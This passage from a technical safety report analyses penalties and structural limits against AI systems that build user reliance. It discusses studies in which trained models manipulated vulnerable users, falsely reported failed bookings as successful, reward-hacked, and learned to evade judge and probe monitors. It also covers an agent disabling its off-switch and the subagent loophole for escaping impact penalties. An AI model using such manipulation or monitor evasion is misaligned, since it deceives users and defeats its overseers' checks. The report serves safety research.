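Compared with her first day, she has lost 0.72. A developer who assumes, as Oberman's model does, that her skill hasn't changed would estimate the loss at 0.6. A developer who retests her and uses her current skill of 0.7 as the baseline would estimate it at 0.7 − 0.28 = 0.42. With the updated baseline, she appears to lose less to the app as she becomes less able to drive without it, and the measured loss would fall to zero if she forgot how to drive entirely.

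Developers should therefore report the change in people's unaided ability separately from the loss due to ε, because using a single updated baseline would hide the change in ability and reduce the loss. They could estimate how much ability would have changed without the product by studying people who have never used it, though such people will be harder to find as AI use spreads.

#### Justified trust looks like dependence

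A driver who follows an excellent navigation app on 90% of trips may be choosing sensibly. Sharma and colleagues treat neither deference nor lost skills as harmful in itself. Children defer to parents, and adults sometimes choose to let others decide. But following good advice doesn't show whether someone would also follow bad advice.

### Two apps with the same compliance rate

Two navigation apps might each have users who follow 90% of their directions, even if one shows a full map and explains each choice of road while the other shows only the next turn and keeps up a friendly conversation. An influence score based on usage logs would be the same for both.

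To tell them apart, the developers recruit users who agree to receive an occasional wrong direction without knowing when. Each wrong direction leads to a harmless ten-minute detour that nobody takes unprompted and that users could notice by checking the road signs. In a separate week, the apps give no directions. The figures below are invented to show how the results might look.

| Test | Atlas | Buddy |
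|---|---|---|
| Good directions followed | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong directions followed | 20% | 80% |
| On-time arrivals with directions | 95% | 95% |
| On-time arrivals without directions | 90% | 60% |

If b is how often people would take a road anyway and f is how often they take it when the app recommends it, then

ε = (f − b) / (1 − b)

For the detours, b is 0, so ε is 0.2 for Atlas and 0.8 for Buddy. The same formula explains the equal compliance rates. Atlas's users would have taken 87.5% of the recommended roads anyway, while Buddy's users would have taken only 50%. (Atlas's users might instead be checking each direction and following the good ones, which the single number ε can't represent. Either way, Atlas could send them on far fewer detours.)

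The silent week measures dependence, which the test with wrong directions can miss. Some users might spot every wrong direction and still get lost without the app.

Newcomers should take both tests too. If they follow 80% of Buddy's wrong directions on their first day, they arrived with that trust, and it would be a mistake to penalize Buddy for building it. Buddy could still use the influence that trust gives it.

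People who have agreed to receive wrong directions will probably check them more carefully, so the test is likely to understate ε. Each error they discover may also reduce their trust, as it did in Jones and colleagues' experiments. Developers should therefore keep the errors rare and spread them across many users.

Confirming a low level of influence therefore takes many tests. If users follow none of n independent wrong directions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. To confirm that ε is below a cap of 0.02, a developer would need about 150 wrong directions that no user followed. Even then, the result would apply only to the average user and to the kind of error tested.

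Giving people deliberately wrong advice is unacceptable when they might act on it and come to harm, as with medicine or debt. In these areas, developers could instead compare people's decisions before and after they see the AI's normal advice. To learn how people would respond to bad advice, developers would have to use fictional cases, which people may take less seriously than their own.

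## Adding the estimate to the objective as a penalty

Buddy, the invented navigation app whose users followed 80% of its wrong directions, would still score well in ordinary training because its drivers arrive on time. Its developers could discourage that influence by subtracting a charge for it:

new reward = old reward − w × estimated influence

Here w is the penalty weight. If arriving on time is worth 10 points and w is 5, a trip with Buddy scores 6 points. A trip with Atlas, whose users followed only 20% of wrong directions, scores 9.

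These scores could help a company choose between two finished apps, but they don't identify which of Buddy's messages training should change. If the developers apply the same score of 0.8 to every trip, a trip on which Buddy flattered the driver gets the same penalty as one on which it explained the road, so the estimate has to vary from one conversation to the next. Developers can't test every driver with wrong directions after every trip, so they would usually have another model predict the influence from the conversation. Most of the difficulties with penalties come from errors in that prediction.

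A penalty also doesn't give a system the aim of having little influence. Training strengthens whichever of the system's replies scored best after the deduction. Those replies may leave the driver freer to decide, or they may have influence that the estimate misses.

### Attainable utility preservation

The idea of penalizing an AI for a broad kind of effect comes from research on side effects. A designer who rewards a robot for crossing a room may forget to mention the vase in its path. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a penalty that doesn't require a list of things to leave alone. The method, attainable utility preservation, charges an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals, called auxiliary goals:

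penalty(s, a) = sum over auxiliary goals of |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|

reward with penalty = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for taking action a in situation s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for an auxiliary goal if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The scale is the sum of Q(s, ∅) over the same goals, which keeps the result from depending on the units. The weight λ serves the same purpose as w.

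Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals and could earn 6 points from one and 4 from the other if it did nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner it can't get it out of lowers the 4 to 1. The penalty of 3 is divided by the scale of 10 and multiplied by λ, so with λ at 0.67 the robot loses about 0.2 points. It would still push the crate if doing so earned more than 0.2.

Turner tested the method in five small grid worlds with randomly generated auxiliary goals. The agents avoided side effects that nobody had described to them, and in one test five goals were enough. Turner later got similar results in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules produce complex patterns.

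#### The choice of baseline

A penalty for change needs something to compare with, and a poor choice produces strange behaviour.

| Comparison | What went wrong in Turner's tests |
|---|---|
| The situation at the start | The agent blocked a moving pallet, because the penalty covered changes that were happening anyway |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt |
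| The world if the agent skips only its current action | The agent disabled its off-switch, unless the comparison looked several steps ahead |

The off-switch failure matters most for influence. The agent could disable the switch now or one step later, so its abilities were almost the same whether it acted or waited a step, and the penalty stayed small. When Turner's comparison simulated several further steps of doing nothing, the agent accepted shutdown, and this version passed all five tests. Reliance also builds in steps too small to detect one at a time. A penalty that compared conversations one message apart would miss most of it, so developers would have to simulate the messages that follow.

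For an adviser, a plain answer is again a better baseline than doing nothing. The developers would then penalize a message only for the influence it adds beyond what a plain answer would have added, not for trust the driver already had.

#### The choice of weight

Turner suggests starting with a high λ, the weight on the penalty, and lowering it until the agent does something useful. When λ was above 1, the agents never finished their task. Finishing ended the episode, so they could no longer pursue the auxiliary goals, and the penalty for that exceeded the reward of 1. When λ was too low, the agents pushed the crate into the corner again.

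Lowering the penalty's weight until the assistant seems useful would be risky when the penalty is on influence. User satisfaction is the obvious sign of usefulness, but in the reliance model people who depend on an assistant also rate it higher. A developer who kept lowering the weight until ratings looked good could go past the weight at which the assistant becomes useful and stop at one where it builds reliance. It would be better to calculate roughly what weight is needed and then check the result on people.

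### The weight that stops cultivation

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* doesn't analyse a penalty, so the calculations below extend Oberman's model to include one. Nobody has tested them on a trained system.

In the model, a person's reliance, ε, adds αε to the approval that the AI earns in each round. Suppose the developers' estimate registers only a share φ of true influence, which is its coverage. The penalty is then wφε, and the reward for a message with content worth q becomes

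q + αε − wφε = q + (α − wφ)ε

A penalty therefore acts like a smaller approval bonus, and α − wφ can replace α in the model's formulas. Starting from no reliance and without decay, the first cultivating message gains the AI

γ(α − wφ)η / (1 − γ) − c

With the values used before (γ = 0.95, α = 1, η = 0.01 and c = 0.1), an unpenalized AI gains 0.19 in later approval at a cost of 0.1. Cultivation stops paying once α − wφ falls to about 0.526, which means that wφ has to reach about 0.474. In general, the condition is

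wφ ≥ α − c(1 − γ) / (γη)

The right-hand side equals α times ε̂, the reliance level at which an unpenalized AI would stop cultivating. An objective that would push reliance to 0.47 therefore needs a penalty worth 47% of the approval bonus. Even half the required weight reduces the best policy's cultivating messages from 64 to 37 and final reliance from 0.47 to about 0.31.

The table shows the smallest weight that removes the motive for different values of γ and φ.

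| Discount factor γ | w if φ = 1 | w if φ = 0.5 | w if φ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 1.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 3.60 |
| Any value below 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

If coverage halves, the weight has to double. The last row follows from the reward formula. Once wφ is at least α, reliance no longer increases the AI's reward, so it isn't worth building at any γ. A developer who doesn't know the effective time horizon of the whole training process could use this heavier weight. With these values, a reset also removes the incentive for cultivation at every γ if sessions last 11 rounds or fewer. But that limit depends on the cost of cultivation, while the heavier weight works at any cost above zero.

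#### When flattery pays at once

All of these weights rest on the assumption that a cultivating message immediately lowers the AI's approval. Flattery may raise it instead, which makes c negative. If c is −0.05, wφ has to reach 1.26 at γ = 0.95 and 6 at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0 no weight is enough, because the penalty for a message arrives only in later rounds, which the objective doesn't count.

Developers can solve the timing problem by penalizing each message immediately for the influence it adds compared with a plain answer. In the flattery example, a penalty of 5 per unit of added influence cancels the extra 0.05, even at γ = 0. But this penalty applies only once per message, while the approval the message brings continues for as long as the relationship lasts. If cultivation lowers the reward by 0.1, as before, the penalty has to be 9 at γ = 0.95 and 89 at γ = 0.99, and no fixed penalty works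 at every horizon. A company that trains on ratings of single replies therefore needs the immediate penalty, while one whose objective spans months would do better with a penalty that recurs in every round.

### When the penalty is too heavy

A driver may follow an app closely because its directions have been good. The penalty still applies to her reliance, and if wφ is greater than α, the app's reward rises whenever she relies on it less. Giving her worse directions may be the quickest way to reduce that reliance.

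Suppose the app can give a deliberately vague answer that loses 0.1 in approval and removes 5% of her existing reliance. If ε is 0.6 and doesn't otherwise change, one vague answer lowers it by 0.03 in every later round. At γ = 0.95, the app gains 0.57 × (wφ − α) from this reduction, which exceeds the 0.1 loss in approval once wφ is above about 1.18. When wφ is between 0.47 and 1.18, neither cultivation nor vagueness benefits the app.

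A developer who knows φ can aim for the middle of that range. But if φ could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1, the weight has to be at least 1.58 to work if coverage is low and at most 1.18 to work if it is complete. No weight meets both conditions, so the developer would have to improve the estimate before using it in training.

Basing the penalty on how many wrong directions people follow can reduce the problem, because Atlas's penalty would then be a quarter of Buddy's. Counting the ordinary directions people follow would penalize both equally and push both toward giving directions that people prefer to ignore.

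### Coverage that falls during training

The calculations above treat φ as fixed, but training can lower it. Suppose Buddy can build reliance equally well through spoken reassurance or by greying out every street on the map that is off its chosen route. The estimate registers all of the influence from speech but only a tenth of the influence from the map. At first, speech accounts for 90% of Buddy's influence, so the developers measure a coverage of 91% and set w at 0.6, above the 0.52 they need.

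At that weight, a reassuring message adds 0.076 to later reward but subtracts 0.1. Greying out the map also subtracts 0.1 but adds 0.179, so the best policy is now to stop sending reassuring messages and grey out the map. Estimated influence falls sharply, while drivers may rely on the app as much as they did before. This is the Goodhart effect, and coverage has dropped from 91% to 10% even though the estimator hasn't changed.

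Raising w to 4.7 would make the penalty for the map outweigh its benefit too. But for reliance built through speech, that is four times the weight at which the AI starts to gain from being vague. A single weight can't correct an estimate that captures some kinds of influence well and others badly. The developers would have to first notice the map's design and then include it in what they estimate.

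The test with wrong directions could alert the developers to this problem. If estimated influence has fallen by two thirds but people follow as many wrong directions as before, the penalty has changed how the app influences people but not how much. This check works only if the developers don't also train on the test's results.

### Helpers that the measure doesn't count

An agent could also satisfy a penalty as written and still gain power through someone else. Stuart Armstrong worked this out for attainable utility preservation in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*.

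In his example, a robot earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button. Its penalty depends on how quickly it could reach a red button, which stands for a kind of power the designers want to limit. The robot builds a second robot from nearby parts and programs it to wait two turns and then act freely. During construction, the first robot could still reach the red button in the same number of steps, so the penalty doesn't change. The first robot then does nothing. Under the baseline that skips only the current action, an agent that does nothing never incurs a penalty, so the second robot can gain any amount of power without the first being penalized.

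When the comparison is with a world in which the first robot never acted, the helper's abilities count as the first robot's own, and raise the penalty, only if the helper would obey an order to go to the red button. The robot can therefore lower its penalty by giving up control over what it has built. Armstrong argues more generally that a penalty on what an agent could do leaves it free to restrict its own future options, which turns a limit on ability into a weaker limit on actual behaviour. Penalties for losing ability are harder to evade by building helpers, but an influence penalty is meant to prevent gains.

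#### From built helpers to loyal people

The details of the loophole don't apply well to people. Some versions need a helper that responds to the agent's every choice exactly as planned, and an AI can't program its users to do that. People have their own goals, get bored and change their minds. But an AI doesn't have to build people, and they already have the money, votes and legal rights that it lacks.

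The difference between helpers who take orders and helpers who don't does carry over. A driver who goes wherever her app sends her has a high ε, and a good estimate will reflect that. The users who campaigned for GPT-4o helped keep it in ChatGPT for months longer, but nobody has shown that the model asked them to. If someone had tested them with wrong advice, they might have ignored it as often as anyone else. An influence penalty based on compliance would then have been close to zero, even though their loyalty had real consequences. Developers worried about this would have to test for loyalty separately.

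People often support an AI for reasons of their own rather than because it influenced them. Someone who demands the return of an AI tool she used in her business is defending her own interests. A penalty that counted every such complaint as influence would discourage developers from making anything people would miss.

An AI also has no motive to win supporters unless its objective rewards what they do. If training rewards only approval within a conversation, a campaign by users outside it doesn't increase the AI's reward. But a company that keeps whichever version of a model its users campaign to keep is selecting for models that inspire loyalty, and a penalty in the training objective doesn't affect that choice.

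#### Turner's reply

In 2020, Turner answered Armstrong by proposing that the penalty track how well the agent could achieve the goal it already has, instead of how well it could achieve auxiliary goals. Building a useful helper would raise that ability and therefore the penalty, and the agent would have no reason to build a helper that left that ability unchanged.

The agent might get around this version too, by programming the unfinished helper so that, at every turn, continuing to build and pausing for a turn have the same expected reward. Comparing building with doing nothing would then show no gain. Turner largely agreed with Armstrong that an agent able to restrict its own future actions could undermine the penalty. He thought a better design would probably solve the problem, but he also took the fact that it had remained after several rounds of improvements as a sign that it was harder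 than the others.

Developers could adapt Turner's idea to advice by penalizing each message for how much it raises the approval the assistant can expect later, compared with a plain answer. In the reliance model, the first cultivating message raises later approval by 0.19, so a penalty weight of 1 cancels that gain and makes sending the message a net loss. This holds for every γ, and developers only have to predict future ratings, not measure ε. But the penalty would also apply when the assistant earns a good reputation honestly, since an unusually helpful answer raises later approval too.

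### Manipulation aimed at a few users

Even if such loopholes exist, real training may not find them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides early evidence that it can. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, to earn positive ratings from users played by other language models. After a few rounds of training, the model encouraged users' harmful plans when encouragement pleased them, and told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

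The training scored only one or two turns of conversation, so the model could be rewarded for these replies without a long relationship. Here c is negative, and a penalty that arrives in later rounds has the least effect.

Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy-style conversations so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

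An average would hide a pattern like this almost completely. If an AI has an ε of 0.8 with 2% of its users and no influence over the rest, its average influence is 0.016, which is under a cap of 0.02. A penalty on each conversation could still work, but only if the estimate is accurate for the vulnerable 2%. If developers checked the estimator on a random sample of 150 people, the sample would include only about three vulnerable users.

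#### Filtering the training data

Williams and colleagues tried to stop the manipulation by using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to screen out harmful conversations before training. In one version they also used the rejected replies as examples of what to avoid, which is close to a penalty. Screening often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions worked best in every case.

In the booking task, screening stopped the model from lying about failed bookings. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, which was harder for the screening model to detect. In the therapy-style conversations, the screening model caught much of the harmful material, but the trained model still became consistently harmful because it learned from borderline replies that passed screening.

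Mixing in standard safety examples helped even less, barely reducing the harmful behaviour even when they made up three quarters of the training data. But the examples improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have concluded that the safety training had worked.

Simulated users may be easier to please with harmful replies than real users are. The model is also old now, although the researchers saw the same pattern in other models with up to 27 billion parameters. They also tried scoring up to ten turns, but training became too unstable to show whether longer relationships make manipulation worse.

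### Accurate monitors that failed

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested penalties more directly in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it collect the full reward without solving them. Exploiting such a flaw is called reward hacking, and all ten training runs without a safeguard ended in it.

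The researchers then deducted points whenever a monitor flagged a reply. One monitor was a larger language model acting as a judge. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Both monitors were accurate before training, but most runs still ended in reward hacking.

The model had learned to evade both monitors, although it had no access to either and learned only from the points it lost. When it was trained against the judge, its hacks increasingly took a form that the judge classified as honest work. When it was trained against the probe, it first found kinds of hack that the probe had never detected. Later, its internal activity shifted so that the probe also missed hacks it would once have caught.

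For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that gave the wrong answer in a random 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. Those with error rates of 10% or 30% prevented hacking at least as well as the real monitors, even when the real ones had started out more accurate. Because the simulated errors were random, the model couldn't learn to produce replies that the monitor would misjudge.

A monitor of this kind can make mistakes as long as honest attempts still score higher than hacks on average. According to Wong and colleagues, a hack earned an expected 0.8 points under the 90% accurate monitor, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25. Those figures imply a penalty of 3 points per flagged reply. By the same arithmetic, a monitor that is right 70% of the time would need a penalty of about 4.9 to make honest attempts the better choice. Lower accuracy calls for a heavier weight, as lower coverage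 does in the reliance model.

Developers can't build the simulated monitors, since adding random errors to the truth requires knowing the truth. Several judges might have a similar effect if their weaknesses differed, but the judges tested evidently shared some blind spots. After the model learned to evade one judge, whose accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three judges not used in its training also fell by 30% to 34%. A developer who penalizes influence with one language model therefore shouldn't rely on a similar one to check the result.

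### Designs that worked better

Wong and colleagues also varied how strongly the monitor affected the reward. Light or infrequent penalties didn't stop the model from hacking. Heavier penalties suppressed hacking more, but when the monitor was a probe, they also made the model more likely to change its internal activity. At the heaviest setting, where the deduction grew with the monitor's score, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs. An influence penalty that is too heavy might fail in a similar way, with the assistant keeping its score low by being useless.

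Four changes to the design helped:

- They lowered the monitor's threshold, so that it caught more hacks at the price of more false alarms.
- They replaced some hard problems with easier ones, which gave the model more chances to earn reward honestly. Even without a monitor, only 60% of runs on the easiest set ended in hacking.
- They used a more capable judge. The judges had been about equally accurate before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less of that accuracy as training went on.
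- With probes, they dropped flagged replies from the training data instead of penalizing them. The model's internal activity then stayed the same, although it could still find hacks that the probe had never recognized.

They applied these changes to two other tasks, one of which is closely related to influence. In that task, patients asked medical questions and suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time, and the model could earn partial reward by agreeing with a wrong diagnosis. The original probe penalty didn't reduce this kind of flattery at all. The improved versions reduced it by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without any reward for agreeing. The model gave slightly fewer correct answers with the probe version and as many as before with the judge version.

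In the other task, writing short biographies, the model earned extra reward for facts it had made up. An improved judge prevented this completely, but an improved probe reduced it by only 9 points. The probe caught 68% of fabrications in its own training data but about 30% of those that appeared during the model's training. If the coverage of an influence estimate fell that far, the weight in the reliance example would have to rise from 0.70 to 1.58.

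Wong and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion than the medical results alone would suggest. They stress that no method fully prevented reward hacking without some loss of performance, and that a monitor can't replace a carefully designed reward. They tested a single small model on flaws they could define exactly.

Neither Wong and colleagues nor Williams and colleagues penalized an influence reserve. Their monitors evaluated single replies or short conversations, while a reserve builds up over months and may not be detectable in any one message. Wong and colleagues could also compare the monitor with the truth at every step and see its accuracy fall. Developers who penalize influence have no such record. They would have to test people again after training to learn that coverage had fallen, and a reserve that takes months to build would take about as long to show up in the test.

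## How each approach holds up as systems become more capable

The experiments on penalties used small models, and Kirk's trial of warmth and memory used a model from 2024. Developers will have to apply the same safeguards to much more capable systems, which may build more reliance with each message, plan further ahead, or find more ways around the safeguards. Each of these changes would affect a session limit, a cap and a penalty differently.

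### More reliance from each message

In the reliance model of *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, a more persuasive system has a higher η, the amount of reliance that each cultivating message builds. The table shows what happens to each safeguard as η rises with everything else fixed. The figures are this report's own calculations from the model (γ = 0.95, c = 0.1, α = 1), and nobody has measured these quantities in a real product.

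| η | Reset threshold (rounds) | Longest session that removes the motive | Penalty needed (wφ) | Largest channel loss under a cap of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.6 | 15 rounds | 0.474 | 8 out of 20 |
| 0.02 | 7.0 | 6 rounds | 0.737 | 8 out of 20 |
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 3 rounds | 0.895 | 8 out of 20 |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 2 rounds | 0.947 | 8 out of 20 |

The session limit holds up worst. When η is ten times higher, the longest session that removes the motive for cultivation falls from 15 rounds to 2, and few people would use a chatbot that started over after every second message. The penalty only has to double for the same increase in η. It never has to exceed 1, because a penalty of 1 cancels all the extra approval that reliance brings, however fast reliance builds. The cap's bound doesn't depend on η. A stronger system reaches the cap after one message instead of three, but it can't exceed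 the cap as long as the developer can enforce it.

The thresholds depend on the ratio of c to η, so halving the cost of cultivation (c) shortens the session limit as much as doubling its strength (η). Neither threshold applies to flattery that raises approval immediately.

The penalty column also depends on the estimate capturing enough of the AI's true influence. In the earlier example, the AI began to gain from vague answers once wφ passed about 1.18. If a developer sets the weight just below that point, the penalty works with coverage of at least 40% when η is 0.01, but it needs at least 80% when η is 0.1. A more persuasive system therefore needs a more accurate estimate as well as a heavier penalty.

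Once set, a session counter or a cap on the navigation app's trips keeps working even if nobody can estimate influence. In the model, the penalty is therefore the better choice if messages become stronger and estimates stay accurate, while structural limits are better if estimates become less reliable.

### Longer planning

The thresholds assume that the AI follows the best policy for its objective, so a better planner with the same γ can't make them fail. But training a more capable model may produce a cultivating strategy that didn't emerge in a weaker one. A developer who allowed 30-round sessions because the current model showed no sign of cultivation would be relying on the model's limited ability.

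Raising γ, which lengthens the AI's horizon, affects the session limit less than strengthening its messages does. With η at 0.01, the longest session that removes the motive to cultivate falls from 15 rounds to no fewer than 11 as γ rises. This is because in an 11-round session, even an AI that values later rounds as much as the current one has only ten rounds left to make up for what it loses by sending its first cultivating message.

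The penalty holds up less well. For a patient AI (γ = 0.99), the range of wφ that discourages both cultivation and vague answers narrows to 0.90–1.03, because such an AI gains more from raising reliance when the penalty is too light and more from lowering it when the penalty is too heavy. Coverage then has to be at least 87%, even when η is only 0.01.

Making the AI more patient doesn't increase what a person can lose under the cap, unless the person's own horizon grows too. The cap has to be below 1 − γ to guarantee anything, but γ in that bound describes how much the person's own future counts, not the AI's patience. The bound also holds for every policy the AI could follow.

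### Working around the safeguard

A system can't change a session counter by sending a message, but if it can predict when the session will end, it could time an emotional appeal for the last round. It could also ask the user to save a summary and paste it into the next session, which would restore much of the memory that the reset erased. Developers can block some of these routes once they know about them, for example by barring the system from asking users to return.

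Penalizing measured influence is more vulnerable to gains in capability than limiting relationships, because training rewards any tactic that the estimate of influence misses, such as Buddy's greyed-out map. A more capable model can produce a wider range of tactics, so the estimate is more likely to miss at least one.

A persuasive system might also talk the staff who maintain a structural limit into allowing longer sessions or a higher cap. Requiring approval for such changes from people who don't use the system would reduce this risk.

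### How persuasive models have become

No study has measured how η changes from one generation of models to the next. The closest evidence comes from experiments on political persuasion, which measure how much one conversation changes a stranger's opinion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models for an average of nine minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

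Larger models were modestly more persuasive. A model trained with ten times as much computing power moved people about 1.6 points further. Later stages of training mattered more. The researchers believed two versions of GPT-4o were the same size, yet the newer one moved people 3.5 points further, making it about 40% more persuasive.

If η rose by 40% from 0.01, the longest session that still removes the motive for cultivation would fall from 15 rounds to 10. This is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that η rises with persuasiveness. But it suggests that developers should recheck a session limit after every major update, even if the model is no larger.

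More recent models can be more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, that randomly matched participants with either an AI or a human persuader. Some of the human persuaders were debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the topics together and spent about eight paid hours preparing, yet the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

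The AI's advantage extended to behaviour. In the final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had a neutral conversation, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

The same researchers also found that a structural limit made the AI less persuasive. When they held its messages to about 50 words and delayed each one by about 92 seconds, to match the debaters, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it lost its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching. It made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive each group was.

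A developer could impose such a limit without estimating anyone's reliance. But it would make the AI much less useful to someone who wanted a detailed explanation, and in the experiment the limited AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater. The researchers changed length and speed together, so the experiment doesn't show whether shorter messages alone would be enough. A more capable model might also use its 50 words more persuasively.

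### What personal information adds

The 2025 experiments give only weak support to a common argument for limiting memory, that an AI can persuade people more easily if it knows them. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models participants' initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some versions also trained models on details such as age and party. On average, this made the models only 0.43 points more persuasive, and no version added more than a point.

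Memory may matter more for persuasion over a long relationship. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system for persuading the same user over several years. It records the user's current trust and receptiveness, which strategies have worked, and how the user negotiates. The 2025 experiments didn't test this kind of information. If having it makes later persuasion much more effective, the case for limiting memory will be stronger.

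Over shorter periods, repeated contact seems to matter more than memory. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. The AI remembered earlier conversations, knew participants' answers to a survey, or had no personal information. With all three versions, people felt closer to the AI and reported following its advice more as the days passed.

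Memory didn't speed up either trend. Survey information made reported advice-following rise slightly faster, but from a lower starting point. Because every group talked to an AI daily, the trial can't show how these answers would have changed without an AI. Still, the results are consistent with Kirk's finding that people can become attached to an AI that has no record of them.

### If one conversation is enough

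Limits on relationships do little to stop an AI that can achieve its goal in one conversation. In the 2026 experiments, conversations about political opinions had a median of six exchanges, well within a 15-round session. A reset removes the incentive to build reliance for later, but it doesn't stop an AI from seeking a donation in the current conversation.

One conversation can also produce political action. In two experiments reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models urged people to sign a real petition with their own name and email address. The conversations, which lasted about seven minutes on average, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The researchers paid people to take part, though, and a campaign might struggle to hold anyone's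 attention for that long.

Opinions shifted by an AI mostly drift back. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the debate and canvassing experiments again five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A signature or a donation remains after the opinion behind it has faded, so this is a form of displacement. For decisions like these, developers need safeguards that work within a single conversation, such as keeping the AI away from the decision, showing users its instructions, or penalizing each message immediately.

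The fading also means that lasting influence on opinions probably takes repeated contact. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40% of any shift remains a month later. With one conversation a month, the total shift levels off at about 17 points. With one a week, it would level off near 49 if every conversation were as effective as the first. Later conversations would probably have less effect as the person approached full agreement, but the example shows why a minimum gap between sessions could matter even for a very persuasive system.

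Experiments have not yet shown whether repeated persuasion builds up in this way. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides some of the data needed, having recorded persuasive conversations between AI and 770 Italian adults in four waves.

Repeated contact seems to matter more for attachment than for persuasion. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a single session with a warm AI had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later, but repeated contact in the four-week trial raised it. Limits on relationships therefore still have a purpose, even if they do little against one-off persuasion.

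### Warmer models

Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on 100 prompts. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each reply sought a relationship with the user, from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). The median 2025 model sought a relationship about as strongly as the trial's AI would have at a vector strength of +0.28, not far below the +0.5 at which attachment peaked.

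This trend reflects how developers train their models as well as what the models can do, so a company could reverse it without making its model less capable. People also wouldn't become steadily more attached if the trend continued past that peak. Because GPT-4.1 alone did the scoring, part of the rise could reflect changes in style that it rates as friendly.

Developers risk changing the default persona between versions. A company might ban names and backstories and still release an update that jokes more, claims more feelings and attracts more attachment. A limit on personas should therefore set a maximum score on a fixed set of prompts, and the company should rerun those prompts on each new model. The score is an estimate that training could exploit, so the company shouldn't use it as a reward.

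### Whether better models also give better estimates

If better models also estimate influence better, coverage might hold steady or improve as systems become more capable. Wong and colleagues' experiments on reward hacking offer some support for this, since more capable judges tended to lose less accuracy during training.

The 2025 persuasion study provides more direct evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much people's beliefs would change. They had other models write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to change beliefs the most. This made the open Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive. A learned estimate can therefore identify replies that change real people's beliefs, and instead of maximizing that estimate, a developer could subtract it from the reward.

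But with commercial models, the method added only about 0.6 points. The researchers suggest that these models' possible replies were too similar for choosing among them to matter much. The predictions may also have been less accurate for stronger models, which would be a warning about coverage. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

An estimate trained on opinions may also miss influence on behaviour. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other. In the second, giving information about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing opinions and the least effective for getting signatures. With only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, the researchers could have missed a moderate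 correlation. Even so, developers who want to penalize influence should train the estimate on what people do.

Asking users wouldn't solve the problem. In the 2026 debate and canvassing experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of false claims in a conversation and people's sense that their partner had lied. In the five-day trial, Akbulut and colleagues found that people talking to the AI with memory didn't report disclosing more than others, but the number of personal details in their messages rose faster than in the group without personal information. A better model trained on users' own reports would reproduce these errors.

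Developers can use their most capable model to judge a weaker one, but they have no stronger model to judge the most capable one.

An experiment could test the optimistic view. Researchers would train models of several sizes, penalizing each for its influence as estimated by an equally capable judge. The trained models would occasionally give people wrong advice on harmless tasks, and researchers would compare their true influence with the estimate. If coverage stayed above the 80% that the most persuasive system in the table requires, even for the largest models, the penalty would remain useful as capability grows. If coverage fell with size, increasing the penalty's weight wouldn't be a safe remedy.

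A smaller test would check whether newer models predict the changes in opinion in *Talk2AI* better than older models do. If they did, that would show that estimates of influence are improving for ordinary conversations. Predicting the influence of a model trained against the estimate is harder, and only the larger experiment would test that.

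## Combining limits and penalties in one deployment

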